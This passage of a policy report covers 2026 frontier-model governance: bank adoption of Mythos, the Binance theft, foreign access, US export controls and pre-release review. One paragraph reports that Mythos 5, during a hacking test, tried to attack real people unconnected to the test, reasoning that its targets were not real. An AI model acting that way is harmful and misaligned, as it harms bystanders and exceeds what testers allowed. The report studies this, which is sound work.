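The largest change is in testing. Since 2011 American supervisors had expected banks to validate the models they use to estimate things such as credit risk. On 17 April they replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explained that the new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because they are too new and changing too fast. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even for the models it covers. They promised to ask the industry for information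 about AI "in the near future".

This did not exempt AI from supervision, because banks still have to check the supplier and protect customers' data, but it left them without an agreed method for testing the model itself. Another opinion article in American Banker argued that the old method fits badly because it lets a bank validate a credit model whose behaviour is fully understood in advance, which is not true of a frontier model. In a May summary of an OCC report, the law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote that banks mostly used generative AI for productivity and customer service, but might expand it to "material financial decisions". Testing would matter much more for those decisions than for current uses.

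The rush for Mythos probably did not cause the new guidance, which came out ten days after the model. Three agencies had to agree on the text, and they attributed it to several years of supervisory experience and changes in technology. Officials already wanted faster adoption before Mythos. In February the OCC helped the Treasury develop AI resources for the financial sector that were meant to support "quicker and more widespread adoption".

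It is less clear how the big banks approved Mythos so fast. Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start, so its checks may have begun before the announcement. Other banks began internal tests about a week after the announcement, which suggests that they shortened their usual process or limited the tests to systems where a mistake would do little harm. Limiting the tests in this way would be consistent with the 2023 guidance.

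### The Binance theft

A company's internal controls matter as much as the approval of its suppliers, as a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance showed. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange within minutes, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI blamed North Korea.

Binance published its account a few days later. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the breach began in June and spread through September and October until it reached the computers of engineers who develop Binance's wallets, the software that holds and moves cryptocurrency. Constantin (2026) described in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* how the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Betz (2026) reported in *Binance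 details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* that Binance responded with new security measures.

Commentators differed on what caused the Binance hack. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, Landymore (2026) blamed staff who wrote software by instructing AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert pointed to the company's own AI tools, which had become part of the attack, and to the risks of fake interviews and poor security for AI at work.

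The expert's account fits the sequence of events better because it includes the fake interview as well as the AI tools. The reported events don't show that the hackers needed AI for the other steps. Fake job interviews are a well-known trick, and the hackers had been inside Binance for months. But AI may still make such steps easier. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, though this belief concerns their general methods and does not establish that they used AI for the Binance interview. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected AI to make such thefts much worse soon.

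An AI tool that can act for a company's employees can also help an attacker who has taken over an employee's computer. Checking the supplier does little to reduce this danger, because the risk depends on what the company lets the tool access. Most of the measures that help predate AI agents. Buch's letter lists several, such as giving each account the least access it needs, dividing networks into separate parts and continually verifying users and software.

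The theft is only moderate evidence against buying quickly. A company that took two years to adopt the same tool could have given it the same access, though it would have had more time to notice the problem. And hackers who controlled the wallet engineers' computers might have stolen the money without the tool.

### Whether the threat justifies the hurry

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, the rise came from attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The centre thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

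The rise supports the banks' view that they had little time. The rest of the report weakens the case for getting Mythos early, since a bank that installs fixes promptly and limits access would stop most of these attacks without it. Those measures might also have stopped the Binance hackers, who needed about four months and several steps, any of which Binance could have detected or blocked.

However, "nearly all" attacks may not account for nearly all the losses, because a single successful attack can cost a bank billions while thousands of failed attempts cost it little. The attackers most likely to succeed are those as patient as the Binance hackers. The centre was also describing attacks that had already happened, so its claim doesn't cover flaws in a large bank's own code that nobody has used yet, and a model like Mythos is worth having early to find them.

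Banks also find good practice difficult. OCC examiners have found problems with patching and software that its makers no longer support, and some banks struggle to modernise while keeping old systems running. Buying a model is quicker than replacing those systems, but it will mostly add to the list of repairs. The ECB plans to compare the action plans its banks had to submit by 31 October and share its conclusions with them. This should give a better idea of how many banks have the staff to make those repairs.

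## Foreign governments seeking American models

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that had Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Japan's government got the model in June, after its finance minister raised the matter with the US Treasury. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a newer version in September, after months of negotiating with Anthropic.

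A government that wants an American frontier model can negotiate with the company or with Washington, or it can use a domestic or open-weight model instead. The choice depends partly on the purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models to find out how dangerous they are, which a small team of experts can do. Japan also wanted its banks to search their own software for flaws, which requires giving many more people access for much longer.

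| | Anthropic models | OpenAI models | Main route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Mythos Preview in April; Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their June release; reportedly not Mythos 5.1 before its release | GPT-6 Astra before its September release | The companies, through the AI Security Institute |
| Japan | Mythos Preview by 2 June | GPT-5.5 by 2 June | The US Treasury, alongside talks with Anthropic |
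| European Union | Mythos 5 by 10 September | GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Astra by 10 September | The companies, through the European Commission |

Other governments probably had some access too. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing reached more than 15 countries. Japan's finance minister also mentioned, without giving details, an earlier disclosure about access for the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

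### Britain's early access

The AI Security Institute got models early because developers valued its work. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" that had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

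Early access gave Britain information but no control over the release. In the same debate, one peer said that the institute had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that the institute had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on the risks, but did not offer that power.

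Testing continued after the June shutdown. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a hacking test at the institute in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In later simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. A government that tests such a model therefore takes on some of the danger.

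The relationship became less secure in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, though comparable American organisations had tested it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies and saw the decision as falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic has not explained the decision.

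About two weeks later, a Politico report made the officials' suspicion more plausible. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from the British testers until American authorities had tested them, according to a summary of the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. A senior American official said, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

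That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record, unless the policy only requires American testers to go first. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, and in December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain seems to have lost priority for some models but kept its access. Once a model is public, the institute can buy it like anyone else, but its hacking tests use versions without safeguards, and only the developer can provide those.

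On 16 April, Anthropic's head for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe promised Mythos to British financial institutions "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Four days later, no European bank was known to have it. The White House's objection to a wider release, which became public at the end of the month, may have delayed the plan.

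### Japan's agreement with the US Treasury

Japan negotiated with both Anthropic and Washington. OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026) described talks with the company in early May and a government review of Japan's cybersecurity strategy. Around 12 May, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told her access would take about two weeks. On 15 May, Anthropic head of global affairs Michael Sellitto met the head of the ruling party's cybersecurity group in Tokyo and said the company hoped to cooperate fully, according to *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*.

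Japan gained access on 2 June, about a week later than Bessent had estimated. Katayama announced it late that night, having agreed to coordinate the timing with the Americans. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) is unusually direct evidence of the US Treasury's role, because in it she said that Japan's government and some of its banks were among Glasswing's new members "as had been agreed for some time" with the Treasury.

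Whether American officials had a say in Glasswing's June expansion is an open question, but Japan's case suggests they did. The Treasury had at least promised Japan a place before Anthropic announced one. Katayama had an obvious interest in presenting the result as her diplomatic success, and Sellitto's visit suggests that Anthropic was willing to include Japan anyway. But she also described "difficult coordination" on the American side over classified information and defence, which would have been unnecessary if Anthropic alone had made the choice.

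Katayama said the Japanese government had paid nothing. She called the banks' arrangements transactions between private companies and would not name the banks, but said the participants were mainly the three largest when she first spoke about the matter. Japan also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had already begun working with it. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by then, so the arrangement presumably allowed security work that the public version would have blocked.

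Even with access, testing could not begin at once, because few banks write all their own software and the outside companies that build their systems also had to take part. Katayama did not know when it would start. She pointed out that Japanese institutions run an unusually large share of their systems on their own premises, which she thought might let them develop distinctive ways of protecting themselves.

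### The European Union's five-month wait

The EU started with less goodwill but more legal power. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, calling for ENISA to get Mythos. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing because of the short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity the following week, when, IAPP reported, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its talks, wrote to the Commission offering access to OpenAI's new model and said the company had begun contacting member states.

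Anthropic made its own offer of model access to ENISA after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. But the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source saying the two sides still had to agree on terms.

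One of the terms was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. A model that searches an agency's software for weaknesses has to read that software, and Mythos runs on servers that the agency does not control. The EU would therefore be giving an American company a list of flaws in EU software, or at least the means to make one.

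On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that the agency also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had previously received GPT-5.6-Cyber. ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

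TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasted the five months ENISA waited for Mythos with the week or so it waited for Astra. The comparison makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, because ENISA already had an arrangement with OpenAI when Astra came out but had to negotiate a new one with Anthropic. The American export controls on Mythos 5 explain less than three weeks of the delay.

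The EU's legal power may have helped at the end. On 2 August the AI Act's obligations for the most powerful general-purpose models became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. Anthropic had made its offer two months earlier, so enforcement cannot have prompted it, though the prospect of enforcement may have. The Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference.

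### Reactions to the June shutdown

On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the restriction applied to security staff working for America's allies as well as to its adversaries. In late June Anthropic won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026). That access went to a small group of American cybersecurity firms, and foreign customers had to wait until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

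Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* collects strong reactions from several politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were using. Fable 5 had been public for only about three days, so any hospital trial had barely begun.

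Britain's government was much calmer. Four days after the shutdown, the minister in the Lords said only that Britain was in touch with the US government and monitoring the situation, and that American export decisions were not for her to discuss. She also listed £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI", meaning AI capability that the country controls or can bargain with. Of this, £500 million is for investing in British AI firms and £1.1 billion is for a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip.

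This money is poor evidence that the shutdown changed policy. The investment fund already existed on 1 June, when ministers told the Lords, in Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), that it was not meant to achieve "total UK self-sufficiency". A government is also unlikely to have devised a £1.1 billion hardware plan in four days. The two other programmes that commentators connected with the shutdown came before it too:

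| Response | When | What it committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU technological sovereignty package | Early June, before the shutdown | Proposed measures for chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software |
| Canada's national AI strategy | The week before the shutdown | A promise to strengthen sovereignty and widen the choice of AI tools |
| British £1.6 billion | Fund by 1 June; full sum cited on 16 June | Investment in firms and hardware, with no commitment to a British frontier model |
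| Statements by Retailleau, Carns and other European politicians | After the shutdown | No money |
| Report by British MPs | After the shutdown | A recommendation to the government |

The clearest official response is a report by Parliament's science and technology committee. The committee cited the shutdown and asked the government to define "technology sovereignty", including the balance between domestic capability and dependence on trusted partners, according to Pinsent Masons. The government had resisted listing the capabilities it considers sovereign, citing national security.

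The shutdown's effect on purchases is harder to trace. Bracy cited a Wired article about dozens of European governments, companies and organisations that were leaving large American technology firms, or planning to, for fear of a "kill switch". The fear predated the shutdown, and much of what these customers buy from American firms is ordinary software. The shutdown gave them a vivid example, but it is difficult to identify a contract that anyone cancelled because of it.

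After the events of June, a University of Surrey paper advised countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This seems right, because Anthropic cannot promise a customer anything that American export law forbids, whereas the US government can promise not to use the law against an ally. The government could still break that promise. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

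### How far behind the alternatives are

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once a government has downloaded it, but the model is somewhat behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability.

On 3 December the leading model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

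Other researchers found somewhat larger gaps:

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 6 months for Amazon Ergo |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
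| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows are a reason for caution. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were further behind on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for published questions, so public tests may make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI put the average difference on its own scale at about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a noticeable but not enormous step.

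The AI Security Institute's figure is the most relevant to a government that wanted Mythos, because it concerns hacking. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so at a lag of four to seven months, an open model should have matched it between August and November. It may have taken longer, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. ENISA waited about five months for access to Mythos. A European agency that had started using open models in April would have had weaker tools all summer, but perhaps not much weaker by the end of the year.

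Raschka's comparison leaves out models that are not public, such as Mythos, so the gap to the strongest existing models is larger than 93 days. Moonshot also deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version scored 33%, so the new one is still a large improvement for defenders who want to run a model themselves.

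The case for an open model is better for ordinary office work and programming. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's maker charged half as much for it as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, and that it scored above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on a different index. An agency that runs the weights itself pays for chips and staff instead.

The main objection to Chinese open models is political. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer who advises Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the country should not rely on them, "for obvious reasons". A government that agrees can choose Amazon Ergo and accept about three more months of lag. The government would then be protected from a shutdown of its current version, but would still depend on an American company for the next one.

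Tarassenko wanted Britain to train its own model and thought this would cost "millions of pounds, not billions". The minister promised only to raise it with her department. A model on that budget might be useful for public services, especially if it used British data that other developers lack, but it would be very unlikely to match Mythos. The government's strategy is to become indispensable in other parts of the industry, such as chips, so that Britain has something to bargain with. This is more affordable than competing with Anthropic, but it will not help an agency that needs a model soon.

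### American exports and controls

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which directed the Commerce Department to support the export of packages of American chips, models, security measures and applications. Packages the department selects are eligible for federal loans and loan guarantees. Less than a year later, the same department issued the June directive against Anthropic's models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described applying export controls to both models and providing access to them as unprecedented.

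The two policies can coexist if the controls affect only the few models that officials consider dangerous. On the day the department lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Washington was also prepared to help Japan, an ally, get such a model, and the request about British testers was only for a delay.

The June directive also covered Fable 5, an ordinary commercial product with limits on its hacking ability. A foreign ministry or hospital that buys American AI now has to consider whether it might lose access over a security concern unrelated to its own conduct. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested that the directive might be only the first step in governments treating AI development as a security matter. If so, promoting exports will be harder, because customers with a choice will want a second supplier.

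### China's draft controls

The most likely second supplier is Chinese, at least for open models, but China is considering export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

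The Chinese draft would control the transfer of the technology itself but let foreigners keep using a Chinese model remotely. This is nearly the reverse of the American directive, which stopped foreigners from using two models on Anthropic's servers. Remote use leaves a foreign government most exposed because the supplier can end it at any time.

The draft is more lenient toward open-weight models, exempting technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifying licensing for future open-source exports. A government that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore keep it, but Beijing would have a say in whether the next model was also released with open weights. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and will until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese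 AI* (2026).

Chinese agencies mostly rely on domestic models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and many Chinese local governments adopted models from the domestic company DeepSeek in early 2025. China has also regulated generative AI services offered to its public since August 2023, though those rules do not directly govern what agencies buy. Its limits on foreign hardware are more explicit. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, so Chinese agencies, too, are giving up some performance to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

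## The voluntary review of models before release

Most civilian agencies had no access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers give the government access to models before anyone else. Participation is voluntary, and the White House has kept the detailed rules secret.

### How the order works

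Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to design a framework with developers. Under the text in the Federal Register, a review can have four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that passes a threshold in the classified tests.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
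3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how officials may use the model.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The Commerce Department has only an advisory role in this, although it was already testing models. On 5 May NIST (2026) announced expanded agreements between developers and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), which cited the Washington Post, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed that month over who should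 test models. The order mostly settled the dispute in the NSA's favour.

Many news reports, including WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the 30 days as a period before public release. The order places the period before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners" and sets no interval between that release and the public one. If a developer uses the full 30 days and then gives its partners two weeks of exclusive access, the public gets the model 44 days after the period begins. The timing also matters to agencies. Several Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic announced it, so a review timed by the announcement could have begun after they had the model.

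The bar on mandatory licensing only prevents officials from using section 3 as authority to require a licence, clearance or permit for a new model. The order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

A developer also cannot opt out of the NSA's decision to label its model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The NSA might not tell the developer about the label, because the order requires it to share its assessments only "as appropriate". However, the order places no duty on a developer whose model is labeled, and the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased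 model that the developer declined to provide.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House had planned to sign a very similar order on 21 May, and Axios (2026) published the draft the next day. The draft differed from the final version mainly in setting a period of "up to 90 days" before release to other trusted partners (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising a Politico story, reported the period as "at least 90 days" before release, which would have been a much heavier burden.

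Officials briefed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and trade groups on the draft that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A senior adviser to Trump had alarmed the industry by comparing the plans to the way the Food and Drug Administration oversees new medicines, although the draft barred mandatory licensing, as the final order did. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to unnamed sources in a story carried by the television station KRDO.

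Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute. He said he thought the order could have been "a blocker" to America's lead over China. It is less certain who persuaded him:

| Person or company | Position | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Opposed the 90-day draft and at first resisted its revival | Unnamed sources in several outlets |
| Elon Musk | Urged Trump not to sign | Reported by the Washington Post; Musk called it false |
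| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Urged Trump not to sign | Reported by the Washington Post; Meta said he spoke to Trump only afterwards |
| OpenAI | Supported the draft | Reported by Politico |
| Some AI companies | Wanted about 14 days | Unnamed sources |
| Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross | Revived the order | Unnamed sources; Bessent defended the final version publicly |
| Anthropic | Welcomed the final order | Its own post on X |

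The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports the denials by Musk and Meta. Musk said that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign it.

WIRED has the fullest account of the revival, drawn mostly from unnamed sources, including officials. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend, and on Monday 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days. Aides finished the text the next morning, and he signed it that day.

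CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the shorter period as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and those who shared the industry's fear of regulation. If so, the industry got more of what it wanted, since 30 days is much closer to 14 than to 90. The rest of the text barely changed, which supports WIRED's account that the companies and Sacks objected mainly to the length of the review.

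Senator Bernie Sanders said that the result "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the voluntary scheme would lead to wider government control over AI. Bessent defended the voluntary approach on 3 June, FedScoop reported.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was the first company to limit a release in advance at the government's request. On 26 June it introduced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of customers, although the framework was not due until August. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a source who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. The source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

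OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the government had asked for the limit. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. Sol did about as well as Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while writing a third as much text. It had not reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the code of Chrome and Firefox, it found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

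*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that about 20 organisations took part at first. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI described a looser process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. All three models became public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

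A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The denial is legally correct, but it leaves out the pressure on OpenAI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the preview. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. Twelve days before that conversation, his department had issued the directive that led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models. Fear of similar treatment gave OpenAI a strong reason not to refuse, though it cannot explain all of the company's cooperation, which began before the shutdown.

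Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the arrangements since Mythos an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. That seems fair for June, when nobody had published the standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet and a company left off the list of customers had no way to appeal.

### The framework companies saw and the public did not

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but it would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Meta had been slower than the others to cooperate. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June the White House was still urging Meta to submit models for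 review, as OpenAI and Google did.

Sources briefed on the meetings described the main terms to Axios. A covered model is closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights. It also has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses a national security risk, though the framework defines neither term clearly. The government would hold the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

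The sources also said that "employees" would have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that this seemed to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company under review would lose a month of sales, and its researchers would have to work with an older model. The review would also address the danger of internal use, which a review before release normally misses because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before offering it to anyone.

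The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a check before release matters more for an open model. The practical difficulty is that the open models Washington worries about most are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But American developers could have submitted their open models. Some told Nolan that exclusion might hurt them, because customers could prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others saw an advantage in facing fewer obstacles than the leading companies.

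Several critics objected more to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. CBS News confirmed on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the White House had still not released it. The public may also be learning less from the tests than before. In a June letter, Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

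Keeping the hacking tests classified makes sense because a developer could train a model to stay just below a known threshold. That reason does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that NIST publish criteria for these partners. A power company, for example, could then find out why it had not received a model that its competitor was using.

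The White House has not published a list of the companies that have joined the arrangement, but Nolan reported that those at the August meeting agreed to it. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. This and the September request that British testers wait for American ones suggest that the leading companies' models are routinely reviewed before release, though it is unclear how closely these reviews follow the framework.

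### The NSA as tester and customer

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that his agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He said the agency was talking a great deal with frontier developers, but did not name them. Nothing he said established that any company had yet given the NSA an unreleased model under the order.

DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a model on the government's own computers or testing the security of classified networks. The NSA has uses for a model besides judging how dangerous it is. The New York Times had reported that month that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

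The agency that decides which models qualify for early government access therefore also wants to use them. Under the order, its director helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it, so a low threshold would bring the NSA more models. Liu criticises this concentration of authority because nobody outside can catch a mistake. She suggests that independent, government-funded research centres assess the models while agencies keep the final decision. The added time might be a problem because the whole period is 30 days.

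Kosiba's remark is good evidence that the NSA strongly wants models, but that demand may not have produced the review. According to The Standard, concern about Mythos prompted the order, and officials could have wanted a review for that reason even if the NSA had no use for the models. The NSA's other work still gives developers a reason to negotiate carefully over the "use" terms that the order mentions. The order does not specify whether officials may use a model for intelligence work during the 30 days.

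### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) said that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving reports of flaws and deciding which were most urgent. A senior official said that closed models, including Mythos, would search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

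*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports, removes overlaps and ranks what remains. It then passes selected reports to VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform where people who find flaws can work with the software's makers. VINCE has existed since 2020 and CISA already used it, so the new part is the initial sorting.

Sorting reports should help maintainers who receive several about the same flaw. But by November, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and a clearinghouse does not write patches. Its usefulness will depend on how many reports it can discard before they reach volunteer maintainers.

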